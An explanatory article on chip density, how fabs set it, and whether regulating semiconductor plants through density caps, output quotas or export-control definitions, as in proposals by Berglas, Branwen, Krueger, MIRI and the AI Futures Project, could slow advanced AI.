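# Limiting chip density by regulating semiconductor plants: could it slow advanced AI?

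## What is chip density, and how do chip plants determine it?

Chip density is the number of transistors on each square millimetre of silicon. Transistors are the electronic switches that make up most of a computer processor, and large AI processors now hold more than 200 billion of them. Chip plants, or fabs, have increased density in almost every generation of manufacturing technology since the 1960s, which has given AI developers part of the computing power they use. Some people who want AI to advance more slowly have therefore proposed that governments regulate the plants by capping the density or number of chips they make.

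### From blank wafer to AI processor

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. The plant builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, repeating much the same cycle for each. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes this cycle. It was written for ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. The plant first deposits a thin film of material on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a substance that changes chemically under light. In the next step, lithography, a machine shines ultraviolet light through a reticle, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the pattern and focus it on the resist. Chemicals then wash away part of the resist, and gases or liquid baths etch the pattern into the material underneath. For some layers, the plant also fires ions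 into the silicon to tune how well it conducts, which forms the transistors.

The lithography machine prints the same pattern repeatedly across the wafer, and each copy becomes one die, the rectangle of silicon most people picture as a chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*, and they must all line up to within nanometres. Plants use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for the layers with the smallest features and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the rest.

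After adding the last layer, the plant tests the dies, since a single speck of dust can ruin one, and cuts the wafer apart with a diamond saw. Packaging a simple chip then takes little more than a base with metal connections and a lid that spreads heat. An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Manufacturers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor die. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies with many parallel connections, so more data can move at once. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, calls its main method for joining processor dies and HBM stacks CoWoS. The "AI chip" that a data centre buys is this whole package, which may contain several dies.

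### Where density gets fixed

Lithography sets the basic limit. Engineers express it with the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML describes as the equation that determines how small a chip's transistors can be:

smallest printable feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ is a factor for the difficulty of the process, which cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and with the standard NA of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres.

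Plants can get below these floors by splitting one layer's pattern over two or four rounds of printing and etching. Density therefore also depends on etching and deposition, and the extra steps create more chances for error.

Density depends on the chip's design as well as the plant's machines. Before production, the manufacturer writes design rules for the process, such as how close two wires may run, and creates libraries of standard circuit blocks from which the chip's designer chooses. Density "heavily depends" on those choices, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*, so two chips from the same production line can differ considerably. Circuit types also shrink at different rates. When TSMC quotes a gain in "chip density", it assumes a die with 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analog circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process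 technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The die's density is final once the plant has etched the last layer, and testing, cutting and packaging don't change it.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "5 nanometre" or "2 nanometre". The names once tracked a physical dimension but no longer do. TSMC has made "2-nanometre" chips in volume since late 2025. Yet according to the blog post *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the industry's roadmap forecasts that the half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring repeated lines) will not reach 8 nanometres until 2033, five years later than an earlier edition forecast.

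### Density, clock speed, performance and output

People who argue about slowing chips often conflate four quantities: transistor density, clock speed, performance per chip, and the number of chips made. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second at which the transistors switch in step, and it has been roughly flat since 2004, according to Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*. So when someone says that chips keep getting "faster", they usually mean performance per chip, the number of arithmetic operations a chip can carry out each second. The number of chips made depends on how many wafers the plants process and how many working dies each wafer yields.

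Two identities connect them:

performance per chip = density × silicon area × clock speed × operations per transistor per cycle

total compute produced = performance per chip × number of chips

Density is only one of several factors that affect a chip's performance, and performance can rise a lot while density stays about the same. This happened in 2017, when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, moved from the P100 to the V100. The transistor counts and die sizes below come from the hardware site Wccftech, and the performance ratings come from OLCF's *Volta Architecture* (2018), a set of slides hosted by a US supercomputing centre. The densities are the transistor counts divided by the die sizes.

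| | P100 | V100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 16 nm | 12 nm | – |
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 21.1 billion | 1.38 |
| Die area | 610 mm² | 815 mm² | 1.34 |
| Density, per mm² | 25.1 million | 25.9 million | 1.03 |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, trillion operations/s | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| AI training, trillion operations/s | 10 | 120 | 12 |

Hardly any of the twelvefold gain in peak speed required denser transistors. The node name dropped from 16 to 12, but density barely changed. Nvidia made the die a third larger, and the extra transistors account for most of the 1.5-fold gain in ordinary arithmetic. The other factor of eight came from tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices. They take 16-bit numbers as input, whereas the P100's figure is for 32-bit numbers. A multiplier for shorter numbers needs far less circuitry, so more of them fit in the same space. Few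 real training jobs can have sped up twelvefold, because these are peak ratings and memory bandwidth rose by only a quarter.

Nvidia more recently raised performance again without adding transistors. Its Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra processors use the same process and the same 208 billion transistors, but Wccftech lists 10 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision for Blackwell and 15 quadrillion for Blackwell Ultra, with no change at 8-bit floating point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia gave up performance in other number formats to achieve this and that Blackwell Ultra draws 200 watts more.

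A larger die also means fewer chips per wafer. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 115 dies of the P100's size or 86 of the V100's. Incomplete dies at the edge and defective dies reduce the number of usable chips further.

### Moore's law in 2026

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year; in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Moore's law is popularly understood as this doubling, but his original claim concerned the number of components at the lowest cost per component. Constantin argues that by this standard the law broke down long ago. She cites an estimate by the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28-nanometre node and has risen since. This is one firm's estimate, and it ends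 at 3 nanometres. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC lists cost among the improvements that its coming A14 node offers over 2 nanometres, but gives no figure.

Density itself is still rising. TSMC's own claims for its recent and coming nodes, from TSMC's technology pages and the April 2026 announcement by TSMC (2026), run as follows. ("A16" stands for 16 ångströms, or 1.6 nanometres, and is as much a label as the others.)

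| Node | Claimed density gain | Compared with | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 3× (logic) | 16 nm | 2018 |
| N2P | 1.2× (logic), 1.15× (chip) | N3E | N2 family since 2025 |
| A16 | up to 1.10× (chip) | N2P | 2027 |
| N2U | 1.02–1.03× (logic) | N2P | 2028 |
| A14 | over 1.2× (logic) | N2 | 2028 |
| A13 | 6% less area | A14 | 2029 |

Tom's Hardware quotes a TSMC executive saying that the A16 process will be ready in 2026 but that volume production should begin in 2027.

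Chip density is growing more slowly than it used to. The step from 16 to 7 nanometres tripled logic density in about four years, or roughly 30% a year, while the step from N2 to A14 amounts to less than 10% a year. A13 is A14 with every length reduced to 97%, which saves about 6% of the area (0.97² ≈ 0.94). According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the densest chips on the market around the end of 2025 were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020, whereas a doubling every two years would have made them more than five times as dense. (The M1 was unusually dense for its time, so this comparison slightly understates progress.) The same post attributes much of the slowdown to SRAM, the fast memory that sits on the processor die. TSMC's improved 3-nanometre process used an SRAM cell of the same size as its 5-nanometre process, and the 2-nanometre generation is expected to bring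 a gain of just under 20%.

Manufacturers make these choices years ahead. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach high volume. The densities that plants will offer for the rest of the decade are therefore mostly settled, unless something goes wrong or someone intervenes.

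### Why packaging now supplies part of the gain

Transistors are now shrinking more slowly, so designers who want more of them can use more silicon instead. But the size of a single die is limited too, because a lithography machine can expose only a little over 850 square millimetres through one reticle. Nvidia's main AI dies have been close to that limit since the V100.

Chipmakers can get past the reticle limit on die size by joining dies. Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting Blackwell for Nvidia, described two dies at the reticle limit that work as one processor across a link carrying 10 terabytes per second. They said each die is first made as large as possible because signals that stay on one die travel with less delay and use less energy. Their figures imply that density rose about fivefold between the V100 of 2017 and Blackwell in 2024, from 26 million to at most 130 million transistors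 per square millimetre, doubling roughly every three years. Transistors per processor rose tenfold, doubling about every two years. That kept pace with Moore's law, but only because Nvidia doubled the silicon in the package.

TSMC plans to take this much further. It now produces CoWoS packages 5.5 times the reticle area and has scheduled a version 14 times the reticle area for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of HBM. It also stacks processor dies vertically, and expects to offer A14 dies on top of A14 dies in 2029. Stacking two dies doubles the number of transistors above a given area of circuit board without changing the density of each die. The main difficulty is heat, because both dies produce it and it has fewer ways to escape. TSMC calls heat removal a critical issue for such designs.

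Moving the power wiring to the back of the die, as TSMC does in A16, frees space on the front and increases density by up to 10% without smaller transistors. The industry's roadmap suggests that physical shrinking may have slowed partly because packaging and design improvements like this one make it less urgent. It is unclear whether that explanation is right or whether shrinking has become too hard.

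### A density limit and an output limit

Under the proposal, governments with authority over the advanced chip plants would legally limit what those plants may make, so that the compute available to AI developers grows more slowly. They could limit chip density (a density limit), the number of wafers or chips (an output limit), or both.

A density limit and an output limit act on different terms of the identities above. A ceiling on transistor density would not restrict silicon area, arithmetic precision, packaging or the number of chips, and it would have barely affected the V100. A ceiling on performance density, meaning rated performance divided by die area, would have caught the V100, whose rating for AI training rose about ninefold per square millimetre. Neither ceiling would limit production volume. TSMC said in October 2026 that it expects annual capacity for its N2 family to more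 than double in 2027, according to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), and a law that froze density at the level of N2 would allow that expansion. An output limit set at today's volumes would stop it, but a plant that switched its permitted wafers from N2 to A14 could still put about a fifth more transistors on each wafer.

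## Who has proposed slowing AI through the chip plants, and what is their argument?

Between 2009 and 2012 the computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed a moratorium on producing faster computers. He thought it hopeless to stop programming ideas from spreading, and he argued that once research got close to artificial intelligence, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could complete it. Powerful chips are much harder to make, because they require large investments, very precise machinery and many kinds of specialist, from silicon purifiers to logic designers. Governments could therefore outlaw the chips and "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent, since governments control plutonium because anyone who has it can build an atomic bomb fairly easily.

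Berglas asked for two limits in consecutive sentences without distinguishing them. He wanted a ban on faster computers, which would restrict the performance of each machine, and a ban on building chips, which would restrict the number of machines. He seems to have since given up the idea. According to a footnote in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, Berglas told the researchers Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy that he no longer thought anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human ability.

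### Branwen's argument, premise by premise

Branwen wrote the essay in 2012, came across Berglas's passage only afterwards, and has revised the text since. It asks whether governments could slow Moore's law by regulating chip plants. Branwen explicitly doesn't argue that they should, and assumes for the sake of the discussion that someone else has made that case. The argument runs as follows:

1. Changes in Moore's law affect which kinds of software people can create, AI in particular.
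2. Chip manufacture is physically very centralised.
3. The central plants are highly vulnerable to states, though not to small groups such as terrorists.
4. Governments can therefore steer Moore's law by acting on the plants.

The first premise rests on a distinction between two routes to machine intelligence. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a human brain and simulate it in detail. The other route is AI that people design from scratch. The essay cites estimates that emulation would take from 10¹⁸ operations per second for a coarse model of neural populations to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. Forecasters expected supercomputers to reach the first figure by 2019 and the second by 2111. Designed AI might need as much computing power, or far less if programmers found efficient algorithms that evolution had missed. Branwen therefore expected faster chips to favour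 emulation and better ideas to favour designed AI.

On this view, slowing chip progress mainly changes which kind of AI comes first, though slowing hardware and software together might postpone both. Branwen imagines a regulator, perhaps the UN Security Council, that considers emulations dangerous and wants designed AI to arrive before them. Today's campaigners are afraid of designed AI. If Branwen's original premise had held, the policy they have adopted would have done little to stop designed AI and might have helped it arrive first.

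To support the second premise, Branwen points out that fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing and that well-known firms such as AMD and Arm owned no plants. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the old 130-nanometre node, but only five could at 22 or 20 nanometres. Cost explains much of this concentration. A new plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion.

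One objection is that the industry might be centralised only because big plants are slightly cheaper, in which case regulation would scatter production across many small ones. Branwen replies that the savings from scale are far too large for that. Manufacturers get cheaper and better at making something the more of it they make, so dispersal would itself raise prices and slow progress, which is what the regulator wanted. This seems right about the size of plants, but a company could still build its next giant plant in a country that had not agreed to the rules.

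The industry has become more concentrated since then. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), put the number of plants needed for AI chips below 20. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, which carries a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processor dies for AI chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and ASML alone makes the EUV machines. When MIRI wrote the notes to the treaty, most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run.

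The third premise is partly about physical fragility, which Branwen illustrates with fires, floods and power failures that cut the supply of memory chips and disks. Terrorists could not exploit this fragility for long, because chip plants are large, isolated and cheap to guard relative to what they cost, and the industry would rebuild elsewhere after an attack. States, however, have law, inspectors and armed forces, and in 2012 all the leading plants were in the United States or allied countries. Branwen doubted that China would join such a scheme, and was almost certain that nobody would bomb a chip plant to delay AGI. Governments could therefore control the plants if they agreed to, but the premise does not establish whether they would agree.

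Branwen then describes two ways to stop Moore's law. Ending all research would freeze chip density. Manufacturers would squeeze some last efficiencies out of existing processes, and prices would soon stop falling. Eliminating the plants while research continued would cut output, because engineers would know how to make better chips but could produce them only by hand, in tiny numbers. Branwen uses "Moore's law" loosely to mean the falling price of computing, so he can count both as ways of slowing it without choosing between them.

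The trend had held for 60 years, but Branwen argues that nobody had ever tried to interrupt it. Governments had subsidised chip research throughout, and the main chip-making countries had been at peace. Other technologies did decline once rulers turned against them, such as China's ocean-going fleets under the Ming dynasty and firearms in Tokugawa Japan. The argument is fair, since the record of a trend that everyone supported is little guide to how it would survive opposition, but for the same reason that record is no evidence that opposition would work.

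### How scaling changed the first premise

Designed AI has since come to depend on hardware too, because developers build their leading systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train top systems grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. A second MIRI document, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), attributes recent advances "first and foremost" to this growth.

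The hardware for the least computationally demanding kind of brain emulation now exists. About a thousand Nvidia H100 processors, which would have cost roughly $30 million in 2025, can together carry out 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Nobody has used them to emulate a human brain. Developers use such machines to train and run language models instead, so a chip shortage would now hinder the kind of AI that Branwen expected to depend less on chips.

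The new version of the premise supports a limit on compute much better than a limit on density. Even if density had doubled every two years for those fourteen years, it would have risen only 128-fold. The remaining factor of about 12 million came from other sources, including bigger dies, shorter number formats, longer training runs and many more chips.

Better software also advances AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone brought a 7.2-fold reduction, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They conclude that restricting only compute or only algorithms would let AI advance through the other, so their proposed agreement also bans some research.

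Branwen's older view still has defenders. In the discussion below the announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 plan for slowing AI, one commenter warned that researchers would probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Rules for giant data centres would then not be enough. Another replied that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, in which case scarce chips would slow the ideas as well. Neither offered data. A limit on chips would slow AI more than the training figures indicate if the second commenter is right, but would mostly postpone advanced AI if the first is.

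### Proposals that would cut production

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger has made the most far-reaching proposal. In April 2026 he called on governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. He presented this as a step beyond Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centres. Under his plan, governments would compensate the companies and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in chips that inspectors had missed. They might also have to monitor former industry workers in case someone tried to rebuild the industry in secret.

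Krueger's main argument is that if dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments may gradually adopt mass surveillance to find whoever is building it, or panic after a disaster and start bombing data centres. Removing the hardware early would leave them far less to watch. He concedes that the plan becomes less effective with every year of delay, because chip-making technology spreads and more chips accumulate.

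Shutting the most advanced plants would also impose a rough density ceiling, since buyers could get only what the remaining plants could make. Krueger talks of reversing about a decade of progress in AI hardware but doesn't name a node. He thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops have hardly improved lately. This argument is more convincing for the past five years than for the past ten, because a ten-year rollback would undo TSMC's step from 16 to 7 nanometres, which roughly tripled logic density.

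Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, propose keeping the plants open and giving them quotas. Governments would first define a "high-performance AI chip". Each producing country or bloc would then divide its share of an agreed total among its manufacturers, and a manufacturer would need a licence to go above a set threshold. The closest model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which decides each year how much of a controlled drug companies may make, based on projected legitimate use. The oil cartel OPEC is another model. Manufacturers would record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the records with factory output and shipments. A company that cheated could lose its licence, or its access to lithography machines and design software.

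This proposal would limit output and let governments set the size of the quota. Density matters only as one of three suggested tests for which chips count as high-performance, along with memory bandwidth and scores on standard benchmarks. A manufacturer could make those chips denser as long as it stayed within its quota. If governments chose the density test, manufacturers would have a reason to offer chips just below the density threshold, since they could sell those in unlimited numbers.

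In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, a contributor who had worked on it for months suggested a variant, "Plan A*", that would let research on algorithms continue but heavily restrict the supply of compute. The contributor thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases but, in a comment of a few sentences, didn't specify whether the restrictions would apply to wafers, finished chips or data centres.

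Another proposal is to ban or severely regulate faster SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") processors, which apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Graphics processors and AI chips both work this way. The argument is that a halt to all chip-making would meet enormous resistance from other industries, while these processors serve only a few purposes, such as video games, cryptocurrency mining and AI. The proposal gives no figure for "faster", and the category is harder to define than it suggests. Scher and colleagues, who had to define AI chips for legal purposes, concluded that no clear line separates them from other advanced chips, and based their rules on a cluster's total computing capacity instead.

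### Proposals that would keep the plants running

MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but its draft agreement would let chip plants keep operating. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it was used.

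That last limit is set in terms of performance, so the number of chips people could hold unmonitored would fall as chips improve, without requiring the plants to change anything. An owner could keep 16 H100s without supervision, but only four of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra processors, going by their rated speed at 4-bit precision.

The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made on a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. This definition determines which chips the agreement covers. It doesn't limit their density, so a plant could go on making 2-nanometre chips under it.

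MIRI's treaty text on If Anyone Builds It sets out the plants' duties. Monitors would follow AI chips from the production of high-bandwidth memory and processor dies through packaging, testing and server assembly. Manufacturers could sell AI chips only to buyers in member countries, where authorities would normally approve the sale. Chip-making machines would face stricter rules, because an AI chip is useful for only a few years while a plant can make chips for many. MIRI worries that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

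If monitoring or preventing smuggling proved infeasible, MIRI would fall back on banning all production of new AI chips. Inspectors would still have to visit the plants to make sure they had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue because they expect large benefits from using the chips for permitted purposes. They acknowledge that this is less safe, because a country that broke the agreement could move quickly with chips it already had, whereas it might need a decade or more if the coalition had shut down the supply chain. They chose the more permissive version as a balance between effectiveness and what governments might accept.

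The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a course the group calls Plan A.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the plants' role in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would order chip designers and plants to send AI chips only to licensed customers, and auditors in the plants would confirm that every new chip went to a data centre that both sides could inspect. The governments would also find existing chips and move them to these data centres. Companies could then train more capable AI up to a shared limit, which both countries would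 raise together. The scheme would exclude phones and home computers because, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimates, training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and home computers in the world.

Plan A puts no ceiling on chip production and in fact depends on a boom. The scenario includes a payment to every citizen that is tied to compute and rises with production, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for deflation. The plan is designed to get most further progress from larger training runs and as little as possible from new algorithms. Algorithms are information and hard to contain once someone has found them, while a large training run needs a building that auditors can enter. Berglas also saw hardware as the part governments could control, but he wanted to cut it off, whereas Plan A lets it grow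 because it can be controlled.

The two approaches also differ in how much hidden chips would matter. Plan A estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% would give a cheat little advantage while legal computing kept expanding. If the plants had closed and most chips were gone, the same hidden chips could give the cheat some of the most computing power in the world.

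The scenario includes a harsher alternative, Plan S, which would halt frontier AI research worldwide by 2030. Existing data centres and AI systems would keep running, but nobody could train a new leading model or do research on better algorithms. Auditors would track every advanced chip, so Plan S has to cover all the advanced plants, even though it sets no quota for them. One of the authors called it a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". Their main doubt is whether such a shutdown would last.

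### Does any of them cap density?

The table compares what each proposal would restrict. "Sale" includes rules on who may receive a chip, and "use" covers rules on what its owner may do with it.

| Proposal | Density or speed of each chip | Output | Sale | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglas | Yes, no faster computers | Yes, in his wording | No | No |
| Ban on faster SIMD processors | Speed, with no figure | Only of the banned processors | No | No |
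| Krueger | Only as a side effect | Yes, ends advanced production | Existing chips bought back | Existing AI chips removed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No | Yes, quotas and licences | Yes, export controls | Yes, training caps |
| MIRI's agreement and treaty | No | Only as a fallback | Yes, member countries only | Yes, training caps |
| Plan A | No | No | Yes, licensed customers | Yes, rising ceiling |
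| Plan S | No | No quota | Tracking of every advanced chip | Yes, no frontier training |
| Plan A* | Not specified | Supply restricted, means not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The detailed current proposals limit the number of chips, the buyers or the training runs. None of them caps transistor density, performance density or the process node. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, likewise describes their thresholds in terms of total compute, processing speed or total processing performance (speed weighted by the length of the numbers processed).

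One likely reason is that density is a poor way to pick out AI chips. Plants make smartphone processors with some of the same processes as AI chips, so a ceiling low enough to restrain AI would also restrict phones. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests recognising AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their circuits for matrix multiplication, which an inspector could check without any limit on density. The other reason is that most of these authors want to stop or supervise particular training runs, and a developer under a density ceiling could still do a forbidden run with more chips.

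The closest modern proposal to a density limit is a reader's suggestion about Plan S, only a couple of paragraphs long. Governments would stop production of new DUV and EUV lithography machines and then, over some years, shut down the existing ones, which the reader thought would return chips to roughly the level of 2005. Removing the machines would limit chip density and also reduce chip output. The reader expected this to be much harder politically than shutting down AI alone, because it would affect every kind of computer.

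## How could a law define the limit?

A limit on chips has to be based on something officials can measure, and designers will aim just below whatever threshold is set. For example, since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has defined which chips companies need an export licence to send to China, and it has repeatedly rewritten the definitions as designers found ways around them. A density or output limit would pose nearly the same drafting problem, but it would govern production rather than shipments, so it would have to work inside the plant, before anyone has packaged the chip or switched it on.

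### Process node

A plant knows which process each wafer went through, so a node limit would be easy to follow and fairly easy to check. The node is "immediately verifiable by the foundry", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). (A foundry is a plant that makes chips to other firms' designs.)

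Node names are only labels, though, so a manufacturer could give its next process any name the law allowed. BIS addresses this by combining a fixed reference with a physical test. It classes a logic circuit as "advanced-node" if it is at 16/14 nanometres or below, as defined in the 2016 edition of the industry's roadmap, or if it uses non-planar transistors. Current in a planar transistor flows through a flat channel in the silicon surface, while the channel in a non-planar transistor is an upright fin or a stack of thin sheets, which lets the gate that switches it act on several sides. Anyone with an electron microscope can cut a chip open and see which kind it has.

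Transistor structure rarely changes, though, so lawmakers could use this test to set a limit at only a few points. Transistors have fins from the 16-nanometre generation down to TSMC's 3-nanometre one. TSMC switched to sheets at 2 nanometres, but Samsung had already switched at 3, so a ban on sheets would allow TSMC's 3-nanometre chips and stop Samsung's. To set a limit anywhere else, lawmakers would need a numerical threshold.

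BIS did use a number for DRAM, the standard kind of working memory, and needed three attempts to get it right. In 2022 it set the line at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. In December 2024 it replaced that with the figures the industry roadmap gives for such memory: a cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The roadmap's figures came from a theoretical model, and the memory that plants actually sold as 18-nanometre had bigger cells, so some of the plants BIS had in mind fell outside the definition. Since January 2025 a DRAM chip has counted as advanced if it meets any one of these tests:

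- a memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres
- a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (the vertical wires that connect stacked dies) on each die

The same rule corrected a note that said "gigabytes" instead of "gigabits", an eightfold difference. For flash storage, the test is 128 layers or more.

### Transistor density and clock speed

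A law could cap transistor density instead of limiting the node, but one process yields different densities for different chips. Apple's M1 laptop processor and Nvidia's H100 were both made with TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. The M1 has 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres, or 133 million per square millimetre. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. A ceiling of 100 million per square millimetre would have banned the M1, which came out in 2020, and allowed the H100.

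If the law averaged density over the whole die, a designer could also comply by leaving blank silicon between dense blocks of circuitry. The wasted wafer area would add some cost, but the arithmetic circuits would be as dense as before. Lawmakers could instead use the highest density that a process can achieve, as BIS does when it estimates transistor counts. The ceiling would then become a node limit again, based on a figure that the manufacturer supplies.

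Clock speed would be a worse thing to limit. It isn't fixed at the plant, because the company that sells the chip can set it in software. A limit would also affect desktop processors more than AI chips, since desktop processors run at over 5 gigahertz while the H100, an AI chip, reaches its rated performance below 2. AI chips get their performance from doing many operations at once, so their designers could respond to a clock limit by adding more circuits. Lower clock speeds also save power, which would offset some of the cost of the extra silicon.

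### Transistor count, and what foundries have to check

The closest US law comes to regulating what happens inside a plant is a rule about transistor counts. BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its performance limits. Foundries could not easily identify these chips, since customers' contracts may forbid them to analyse a design file, and even with the file it is hard to work out how fast a chip will run. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company combine them.

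BIS had in mind a real case in which dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese company, ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a letter in which John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, says Huawei obtained millions of dies this way.

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company that wants to ship a logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later must therefore presume that it is a controlled AI chip for data centres. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

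- A chip designer that BIS has approved or authorised supplies the performance figures, and they are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the allowance rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text BIS published gives no figure for 2028. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the maximum transistor density of the process. This may greatly overstate the count, so in borderline cases the foundry can run standard software on the layout file instead. Only dies of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later count towards the total.

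BIS thought a package under the limit was very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. Nvidia's figures make that doubtful. The H100 scores about 15,800 on BIS's performance measure with 80 billion transistors, so a 30-billion-transistor chip with the same ratio would score about 5,900, over the control threshold of 4,800. Blackwell Ultra's ratio would give about 8,700. A smaller chip would need proportionally more of its transistors for connections and control, and the area method would overstate its count, so the real margin over the threshold is probably smaller. But any fixed transistor limit will allow faster chips over time as designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor.

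In November 2026 BIS closed two of the three routes to many customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the change gives the government critical oversight of companies that use advanced production in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade newspaper report, explains that the transistor-count attestations no longer work for designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese-backed shell companies from splitting AI chips into dies that each fall below the transistor limit. Designers in these countries now need approval themselves, so BIS largely assesses the customer instead of the chip.

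Sources disagree about how firmly BIS had applied the rule until then. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce the rule, while Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) states that the rule remained in effect. BIS evidently considered it in effect, since its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved one of the rule's deadlines to 31 December 2026.

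### Total processing performance and performance density

The main US limits apply to what the chip can do. BIS defines two quantities:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the chip

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in mm²

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. The applicable die area is the total area of all logic dies made with processes that use non-planar transistors.

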